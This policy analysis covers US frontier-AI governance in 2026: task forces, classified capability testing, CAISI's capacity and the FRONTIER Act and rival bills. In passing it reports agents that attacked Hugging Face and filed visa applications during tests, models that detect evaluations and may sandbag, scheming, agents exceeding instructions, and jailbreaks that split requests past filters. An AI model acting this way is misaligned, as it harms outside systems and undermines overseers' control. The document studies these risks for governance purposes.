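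The task force's report must cover threats to civil liberties, cybersecurity and standards for advanced models, as well as the consequences of excessive regulation. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) goes further in its headline, which presents preventing overregulation as the group's job. A group that studies the costs of a rule can still conclude that the rule is worth having, but a group whose job is to prevent overregulation has been told to worry about regulating too much rather than too little.

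Reports also differ on when the force's 120 days began, but the better date for the deadline is February 12, 2027, twelve days after the accord's last milestone. That date counts from October 15, when the force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, also counts from that meeting, and according to a White House account, the meeting formally established the group for 120 days. MeriTalk (2026) dates the force's establishment to the October 4 announcement, which would put the deadline on February 1, 2027.

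At the October 15 meeting, the force commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". Clayton said Sacks would lead the study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Sacks and Michael are among the officials most wary of slowing development or adding rules that reduce competition, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles have encouraged some oversight, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). A finding of serious risk might carry more weight in the administration if it came from a skeptic like Sacks, but the study may also require strong evidence to reach one.

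The task force divided the rest of its work among committees. Kupor leads one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson leads another on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, lead a group implementing the accord. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

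Michael's committee is developing a system for AI companies to warn the government about "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". People constantly try to jailbreak models, or get them to ignore their safeguards, so if companies had to report every attempt, officials might miss the few that matter. The committee will have to decide how serious an incident must be and how quickly a company has to report it. Speed would have mattered in July, when OpenAI took nine days to realize that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

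In October, it came to light that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests between May and August. This caused nothing close to a catastrophe, but it was another case of agents acting on outside systems during a test. The force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and Clayton cited the case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. He also said that companies are "responsible" if their models hack websites.

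The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of October 13 and announced it on November 5, according to Bracewell LLP's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases that involve AI, recommend enforcement priorities, write guidance for prosecutors and act as the department's contact with Clayton's group. It also absorbed a team the department created in January to challenge state AI laws.

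Prosecutors should notify the task force, at its request, when they want to open an AI case and again before they seek charges or settle. Bracewell expects this to slow investigations somewhat and to give companies' lawyers another place to argue their case. The task force can help enforce existing laws on fraud, hacking and theft, but it cannot make unsafe development a crime. Its instructions also include advising on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

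### What changed and what stayed the same

| Measure | Dangers it emphasizes | What it asks of developers | Legal force on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of control; also discrimination, privacy and jobs | Reports on training, security and test results | Mandatory until January 2025 |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction | Cooperation with CAISI's evaluations | None |
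| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Cyberattacks | Up to 30 days of early access | None |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Unreliable systems and dependence on suppliers | Assurances that systems are controllable and will stay available | Through government contracts |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; unintended hacking | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | None |
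| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and loss of control | Early warnings of incidents, still in development | None so far |

Cyberattacks appear in every row except the one for NSPM-11, though that memorandum includes provisions on protecting AI systems from attack. Biological weapons appear in almost as many rows. Both administrations relied on developers to cooperate with government tests, and neither created a formal license for releasing a model. No president has adopted a numerical definition of catastrophic risk like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

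Biden addressed catastrophic risks and everyday harms such as discrimination in a single executive order, while Trump's measures on frontier models concentrate on national security. Biden required developers to share information about their models but not to provide access to them. Trump's June order requests that access, which could reveal more, but developers can refuse.

Biden's 2023 order named loss of control, but Trump's June 2026 order did not mention it. The September accord included it again, after agents had attacked Hugging Face and other organizations, and the Super Intelligence Force made it one of its three areas of study. Mythos had a similar effect on policy toward cyberattacks. In both cases the Trump administration acted after an event had made the danger concrete, which suggests that it may be slower to act on a danger nobody has yet seen, such as AI help with a novel pathogen.

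### Can voluntary measures work?

The administration mainly argues that AI changes too fast for detailed legislation. Kupor told Axios that the worst thing the government could do is base rules on "a static set of knowledge" and then face unintended consequences. Voluntary measures are at least quick to arrange and revise. The companies signed the accord about two months after the Hugging Face attack, and had dates for carrying it out about two months after that. Kupor also argues that slowing down would not stop foreign rivals.

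Kupor said the government would not "just sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves, and he wants officials to be able to check compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He and other officials believe that outside audits and reports to the board have serious consequences under securities law. For example, if an auditor tells a board that the company's controls have failed, but the company assures investors that they work, shareholders who later lose money could use the audit as evidence of fraud. The FTC might also treat a broken public promise as deceptive.

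These laws give the accord some indirect force, but they work only after someone has been misled or harmed. They also punish deception more readily than dangerous conduct, so a company that announced it was ending its audits might face no penalty.

Critics in Congress say that voluntary measures cannot replace enforceable ones. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the Super Intelligence Force lacks a lasting strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only good publicity. Their objection is strongest when safety is expensive. If an auditor advised a company to delay a model for three months while a competitor released a similar one, the accord would leave the decision to the company. The accord also covers only its signatories, which do not include Microsoft, one of the companies that the Center for American Progress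 lists as developing frontier models.

The Center for American Progress makes a nearly opposite complaint, that the June framework is voluntary "in name only". On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad release in July. The think tank concludes that companies now need the government's permission in practice, under standards that the public cannot see and that a president could use to punish his critics.

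OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the limited release "bad news", so the company evidently did not want it. The think tank is inferring that OpenAI agreed out of fear of similar controls. It also says the controls contradict the order's language on licensing, but that language covers only the section on frontier models and does not limit the government's existing powers under other laws.

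Both complaints can be right. Developers have no standing legal duty to submit their models or complete their audits, yet officials can put heavy pressure on a particular company when they choose to. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it wants Congress to grant that power openly, with public disclosure and review by the courts.

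Incident reporting may be the first legal duty the administration accepts, since Clayton is already considering it. Biden's order shows that a president can compel some reports under an older statute, and that a successor can easily end the requirement.

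## Can the government tell which models are dangerous?

The government can identify some dangerous models, but none of its measures is reliable alone. Lawmakers mostly sort models by the computing power used in training and by the developer's revenue, because both are easy to count. The June 2026 executive order relies instead on tests of what a model can do. These tests assess danger more directly, but they are secret, voluntary and limited to hacking. CAISI, the civilian agency that tests models, has a budget of about $10 million a year and had stopped publishing its research by November.

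### Counting operations and revenue

Engineers estimate the operations used to train a model by multiplying its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by the tokens (words and pieces of words) it learns from, and then by 6. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

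Suppose a company builds a model called Heron with 500 billion parameters and trains it on 40 trillion tokens. Training therefore takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which puts Heron over the 10^26 threshold that most bills use. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the training takes about 83 million chip-hours and costs about $170 million. Few organizations can spend that much on one model, so the threshold is a simple way to exclude universities, hobbyists and most startups.

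It can also leave out some of Heron's close relatives:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Heron with a quarter less data | 500 billion | 30 trillion | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| A larger model that uses only part of itself at a time | 100 billion of 2 trillion | 40 trillion | 2.4 × 10^25 | No |
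| A small model trained on Heron's answers | 20 billion | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | No |

The version with less data might be almost as good at hacking as Heron. The 2-trillion-parameter model could even be better, because the formula counts only the parameters used for each token. The small model would probably be weaker overall, but it could pick up much of Heron's skill in one field. Biden's order set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences for a similar reason.

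A fixed computation threshold also becomes less informative over time. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that needs 2 × 10^26 operations today would need 5 × 10^25 in two years. Some abilities don't come from training. ARTEX, the software the FBI warned about in November, made language models more useful to attackers by connecting them to hacking tools. The total under California's SB 53 includes the computation a developer spends on later fine-tuning, but it can't include the extra time a user gives a model to work on a problem.

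The threshold can also cover harmless models. A developer might spend as much computation as Heron needed on a model that only translates among 200 languages, which would be of little use to an attacker. As chips get cheaper, ordinary models will pass 10^26 operations, including some that are years behind the frontier. The FRONTIER Act would let regulators raise the threshold to exempt those models, but then more of the efficiently trained dangerous models would fall below it.

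Revenue is an even weaker indicator of a model's danger. The bills usually reserve their heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who can afford auditors and lawyers. But a startup with $20 million in revenue could raise Heron's $170 million from investors and release the same model under lighter duties.

A capability test directly measures what a model can do. However, someone has to build the test, and a developer can count computing operations before training but learns the test result only afterward. It therefore makes sense to use the amount of computation to decide which models to test first, and the test results to decide which need stronger safeguards. Small specialized models would still need a separate rule.

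### How testing works under the June order

Executive Order 14409 uses capability alone. The text that the White House published describes the process in outline:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Agencies assess the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark. The director of the NSA decides whether it meets the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the head of CISA and the president's science adviser.
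3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The government must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose the trusted partners, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Developers can decline to take part, and the order sets no score that a model must reach before release. It also doesn't specify what officials should do if a test reveals a serious danger.

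The agencies had 60 days to set this up. The White House said on August 3 that the framework was final but had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or a start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (Campus Technology, 2026) reported that officials met with the largest AI companies that month but announced no agreements afterward. The framework was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, 2026), and no public version seems to have appeared since.

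A 30-day review would take up about 60 percent of the typical time between a leading lab's frontier releases. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap at 49 days in 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. The 90-day review in the order's earlier draft could have lasted until the developer had a newer model ready.

Because the threshold depends on hacking ability, cheap open-weight models and small specialized models fall below it for now. Simon Mattias Koser, co-founder of the AI startup Tzafon, told R&D World that a small model can't yet find security flaws on its own. According to Semafor, Politico's sources said the vetting would cover only American developers' top products. This limit saves effort, but the best open-weight model in AISI's tests trailed the frontier by only four to seven months. A foreign model that nobody submitted for vetting could soon give anyone a hacking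 ability that officials first saw in an American one.

The review may also come too late for models that companies use internally. IAPS's *After Mythos* points out that developers typically deploy their most advanced models internally before, or instead of, releasing them, and that testing of these models is voluntary and uneven. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. IAPS wants CAISI to negotiate agreements that cover internal models, since the existing ones appear to cover only models that a company intends to release.

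### Should the tests be secret?

The government has good reasons to hide the test questions. A developer that knew them could train its model to score well, or to score badly to avoid the "covered" label. The questions might also reveal flaws in real software or the methods of American intelligence agencies. A Semafor column argues that the framework's real use is to let the government prepare early for what is coming, including new means of attack and defense that it would want to keep private anyway. It also says there is probably little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe.

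These reasons don't justify hiding everything. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that officials should withhold details that would help an attacker, but says there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the evaluation criteria. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether officials approved a model on its merits or because of its developer's political connections. They would have the same doubt about a decision to restrict a model, such as the administration's restriction of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June.

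Secrecy also favors the companies that officials have briefed, because they can prepare for a review that their smaller competitors know little about. Officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. However, adding another reviewer would take time. The group also wants NIST to publish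 the criteria for trusted partners, since the order doesn't specify who qualifies for early access.

Under that arrangement, the questions would stay classified, but the public could see more of the rules and an outsider could check the work. The government has already published a conclusion without the sensitive details. Its December 2 statement on encryption, described in The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), gave an assessment of the threat but did not name the affected systems. Outsiders could not verify that assessment, but they could at least hold the agencies to it later.

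### Why a test score is not a probability of catastrophe

A test measures what a model can do under certain conditions. The probability of a catastrophe also depends on how many people want to cause one, whether safeguards stop them, and how well their targets can defend themselves.

A model's risk can change while its test score stays the same. Suppose a model takes over 80 percent of the networks in a test, and 20 groups a year want to use it for a billion-dollar attack. Five get past its safeguards, 1 in 10 of those breaks into a real, defended target, and 1 in 50 break-ins causes $1 billion in damage. The expected number of catastrophes is 5 × 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.01 a year. If the developer released the model's weights and all 20 groups could remove the safeguards, that number would rise to 0.04. If better defenses then halved the share of groups that break in, it would fall to 0.02.

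These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of most of the real values. A higher score is still a reason to worry, because it suggests more attempts would succeed. But officials can't use it to determine whether the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. High scores can also overstate the danger. Models were already beating experts on some written biology tests before the 2025 laboratory trial, in which they gave novices little or no measurable advantage.

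Low scores can also be misleading, because testers may give a model too little time or poor tools. A more patient attacker may get much more out of it, so a low score shows only that the model did not succeed under the test's conditions.

A test also can't show which models are more capable, or how far their abilities extend, once every new model gets nearly full marks. AISI's Zero Energy network, one of the harder tests, took five months to build, and two OpenAI models have already solved it. With 49 days between releases, a leading developer might release three models in the time it takes to build one such test.

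Some models can detect signs that they are being tested, such as an artificial setting or a task that seems designed to tempt them. A model might then behave better than it would in ordinary use. This is a bigger problem for tests of behavior than for tests of ability, because a model can't fake a skill it lacks, though it could deliberately perform below its ability.

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. It warns that finding no evidence of scheming does not prove a model is safe. Even if a test were perfectly realistic, 300 runs without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1 percent. If customers gave the model a million tasks a day, a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 10 failures a day. Apollo therefore recommends also testing whether the controls around a model would contain the damage from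 undetected scheming.

Loss of control is especially hard to test because evaluators have not agreed on how to measure it. On October 16, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an agent goes beyond its instructions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) calls the document the first government effort of its kind. The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. The attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify. The definition excludes cases in which an outsider hijacks an agent with a malicious instruction, because the agent's actions then count as instructed.

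The document advises companies to expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in the companies' controls, and to build ways to stop those agents quickly. It gives companies and agencies a common definition of an incident, but a definition can't show how likely a particular model is to cause one.

Khan (2026) finds in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that even cyber and weapons capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods. The paper, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. Under that framework, CAISI would develop the methods later, together with the companies whose models it would measure. This would give CAISI access to the developers' expertise but also let the developers influence their own tests.

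### Does CAISI have the capacity?

CAISI's legal position is weak because Congress did not create it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June 2025 that he would turn the AI Safety Institute into CAISI, and a later secretary could reorganize it again. Slides from NIST (2025), its parent agency, describe it as industry's main government contact for testing. It was supposed to develop voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. None of these tasks lets it demand a model from a developer or stop a release.

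CAISI also has duties other than testing for danger. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the agency, including spreading AI through the American economy and encouraging other countries to adopt American AI. An official who has to promote a product may be slower to publicize its faults. The administration has since renamed the agency the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

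CAISI has struggled to keep its leaders. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November 8, describes a "tiny" division that hired and lost a director within days in April. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since served as acting director. NIST had about 420 fewer employees by May 2025 after buyouts, early retirements and cuts to probationary staff, according to budget slides from NIST (2025). That figure covers all of NIST, so it doesn't show how many people CAISI lost.

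CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million for the AI Action Plan's tasks on AI readiness. NIST's budget slides for 2027 list an extra $17 million for AI. Even if CAISI received all of it, its budget would remain well below $84 million.

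CAISI used to publish some of its evaluations. One from September 2025 found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were much easier to hijack with malicious instructions than leading American models. By August 2026, CAISI had stopped publishing them, and members of Congress were asking why. As a result, the most detailed recent public tests of American models come from a British agency. ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where federal researchers crash vehicles and publish the results.

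Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress CAISI's findings. Others think the change could bring the agency more prominence and money. The arrangement would be easier to trust if CAISI still published its evaluations, because readers could compare them with other testers' findings.

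*AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary, calls for the government to start rebuilding its expertise now. CAISI's lost leaders and missing reports support that view. However, the NSA has far greater resources than CAISI and extensive experience with hacking, so the government may understand cyber risks better than CAISI's condition suggests. That expertise is less useful for judging biological risks, and outsiders can't see the results of the NSA's tests.

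CAISI's capacity would matter even more if testing became mandatory. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate models before release, but developers could release them anyway if it missed the deadline. Khan concludes that this requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep up. If five companies each released a model every 49 days, CAISI would have about 37 models to test a year. Its $10 million would come to roughly $270,000 per model if it spent nothing on research or new tests.

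In July, Representative Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million, according to FedScoop. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said she would have supported it, but he withdrew it because he could not yet know exactly how much the agency would need.

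## What would Congress require of developers?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill, the largest AI developers would have to publish safety plans, hire outside assessors and report serious incidents. They would not need the government's approval to release a model, although the Secretary of Commerce could suspend one that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Some rival bills would require federal testing before release. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan was then revising the FRONTIER Act in ways that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted.

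### Three tiers of developers

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives sorts developers into tiers by computing power, revenue and spending on AI. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous 36 months and include those of affiliated companies. Developers in each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model; incident reports |
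| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A public safety framework; yearly compliance audits; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Suppose a company called Halden owns Heron, the invented model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. Over the past three years Halden has earned $9 billion and spent $14 billion on AI, which puts it in the top tier. A retailer that earned $300 billion but spent $400 million on AI would stay in the lowest tier even if it trained an identical model, because a company has to pass both financial tests to move up.

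### What Halden would publish

Halden would have a year from enactment to publish a safety framework. The framework would have to explain how Halden decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it tests for that risk, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it decides whether to release the model or use it internally. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements, and Halden would choose its own risk thresholds within them.

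The bill also makes the promises in Halden's framework legally binding. Suppose the framework bars Halden from releasing any model that completes more than 50 percent of a set of weapons-related tasks until Halden has added safeguards. If Heron completes 60 percent and Halden releases it without the safeguards, Halden has broken the law and could owe up to $1 million a day, about 12 percent of its average daily revenue. But the bill also lets Halden change its framework. Halden could raise the threshold to 70 percent the week before the release and publish its justification up to 30 days later, provided the new threshold still met the federal minimum.

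For each new or substantially changed model, Halden would have to publish a report on the model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, including the results. It could black out trade secrets and security details if it explained why and sent the Under Secretary a complete copy. The report would be due by the time the model is released, so the public might first see it that day.

The bill would require Halden to get official approval for the release only if the Secretary had already suspended Heron under an emergency order. The closest requirement to a license is registration, which bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without filing a yearly statement and paying a fee. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill does not let the Under Secretary reject it because a model is dangerous.

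### Auditors and verifiers

Every year Halden would hire an auditor to check whether it had followed its own framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the findings. Halden would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

Such an audit cannot show whether the framework is adequate. Very large developers would therefore also have to hire a licensed independent verification organization to judge whether their safeguards meet the bill's net-benefit test. This verifier can see unredacted records, and its work covers models that Halden uses only internally. It reports to Halden and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months.

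Suppose the verifier reports on March 1 that users can get past Heron's filters by splitting a request for weapons help into small pieces. Halden has until March 15 to describe how it will respond. The verifier then has a week to give its opinion of the plan, and Halden must send that opinion to the Under Secretary by March 31. Halden could owe up to $1 million a day for missing these steps or misrepresenting what it has done. The bill sets no penalty for a company that meets every deadline but rejects the verifier's advice, though the Under Secretary's regulations might require corrective action in some cases.

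Halden also chooses and pays its verifier, so lenient verifiers might attract more business. To counter this, the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Verifiers would worry mainly about losing their licenses, because the bill protects them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence.

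The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the requirement would apply to developers a year after the first verifier with room for clients receives its license. If the rules take the full 180 days, the requirement would begin about 18 months after enactment at the earliest. A leading developer that released a model every 49 days would release eleven models in that time.

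### Reporting incidents

A developer in any tier would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary. The term covers:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a model;
- a model's deception of its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

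If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

The 72 hours begin when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has happened. OpenAI realized on July 20 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so its report would have been due by July 23. It disclosed the breach two days earlier, according to the dates in Broadband Breakfast's account. The rule would have changed little in this case because most of the delay came before OpenAI knew what its agents had done.

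The list also leaves out most misuse. In 2025, suspected Chinese state hackers used Anthropic's coding tool in a hacking campaign. Anthropic probably would not have had to report it, because the model was following its users' instructions, nobody is known to have taken its weights, and the harm was far below the catastrophic threshold.

Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. These reports would be confidential, although state attorneys general could request them. Congress would get anonymized totals of the incidents once a year, starting by January 2028.

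### Stopping a model

An emergency order can restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary of Commerce could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

If Halden received such an order on May 1, it would have to comply at once. It would have until May 11 to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. The Secretary would have 30 days to decide. The provisional order would lapse on June 15. To keep Heron off the market after that, the Secretary would first need to issue a final order with written findings. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts.

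No court could review the provisional order until there was a final one, except on constitutional claims. Halden might therefore lose 45 days of sales, or about $370 million if all its revenue came from Heron, before a judge considered the evidence. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, more than Halden's daily revenue, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

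The order would also cover altered versions of Heron and any smaller model that Halden later trained largely on Heron's answers, even if that training used far fewer than 10^26 operations. The order would be much less effective if Halden had already published Heron's weights, because people who had downloaded them would still have their copies.

The bill makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. That might have prevented the Commerce Department from using export controls against Anthropic's models in June, but only if the department acted substantially because of such a risk. An official could still cite another reason, such as keeping technology away from a rival country.

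Anthropic wants a judge involved earlier. Under its draft bill, as described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court in Washington to halt a model, and could do so only for dangers from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model's escape from control. This would better protect companies from mistaken or political orders, but it could delay action in an emergency. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in the question.

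### The draft behind the bill

The Great American AI Act, the June discussion draft, would have imposed many of the same duties on developers. They would have had to publish frameworks and submit to audits by verifiers under the Commerce Department's oversight, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Among other things, the draft would also have raised fines for fraud committed with AI and given CAISI a basis in law.

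The draft used a single revenue threshold of $500 million a year, as Hendrix explains in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover some smaller companies and ease the duties of some larger ones. A startup that earned $20 million a year but had spent $1 billion on AI would have been exempt from the draft's main duties, but the FRONTIER Act would require it to publish a framework and undergo audits. A frontier developer that earned $1 billion a year would have needed a verifier under the draft but would not need one under the FRONTIER Act.

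Two technology trade groups supported the draft, but the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu of California, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called it the best federal safety framework for frontier AI so far, but argued that its limits on state law would make it do more harm than good.

According to Saxena, Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a package combining it with the draft's other parts. The House science committee had approved eleven bills containing most of those other parts in July, but none had reached the floor by September.

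### Bills that would test models first

The Los Angeles Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) described the FRONTIER Act as the strongest federal regulation of the industry yet. A Senate bill from September 2025 is stricter, at least on release. The bill, from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would require the Energy Department to set up a testing program within 90 days and developers of the most powerful systems to take part.

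Accounts of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill differ on whether a model would have to meet safety criteria before release or only be submitted for testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a duty to submit models for testing. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that a system could not enter commerce until it met safety criteria. Under the stricter reading, Halden could complete every test and still have to keep Heron off the market. Fines under the bill would be at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, while $1 million a day is the maximum for most violations of the FRONTIER Act.

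The Energy Department would also have 360 days to recommend a permanent oversight system, which could include licensing. It would have to consider whether AI might reach superintelligence, and nationalization would be an option, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. MIRI, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence an existential threat, welcomed this.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a more limited version on November 10. Under their American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days to review a covered model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews,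 CISA Resources*. That exception protects developers from agency delays, but a dangerous model could be released because an understaffed agency hadn't finished its review.

Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report incidents within 15 days, but it would not require tests. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's figure. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If each new model counts as a separate system, Heron would not be covered at first, because it would have no revenue from the previous year.

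The newest proposal is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline on November 19. It would require developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents. It would also provide for outside checks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

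| Proposal | Government's role before release | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | None, unless an emergency order is in force | House Energy and Commerce Committee; rewrite under way |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Mandatory Energy Department testing | Senate Commerce Committee |
| American AI Security Act | NSA review of up to 60 days | House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees |
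| AI Kill Switch Act | Rules to ensure that companies can shut systems down | House Homeland Security Committee |
| SAFE AI Act | Not settled in public | Outline only |

### The rewrite and the new Congress

Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would require companies to report more kinds of safety incidents. It would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to develop its next models largely without people, known as recursive self-improvement. The new version would leave stronger state laws in place. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet signed on.

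The July bill already covers internal use of frontier models, but it has no specific rules for AI that does AI research. That research could make a company's models much more capable between one six-monthly assessment and the next, while fewer employees understand each change. With a disclosure rule, officials might learn how much of the research AI systems were doing, but the rule would help less if each company could measure that share in its own way.

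In January, Democrats will take over both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. They will choose the committee chairs, who can subpoena companies and decide which bills get hearings. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed by then. Trahan will no longer need a Republican partner to get a hearing. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership, is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

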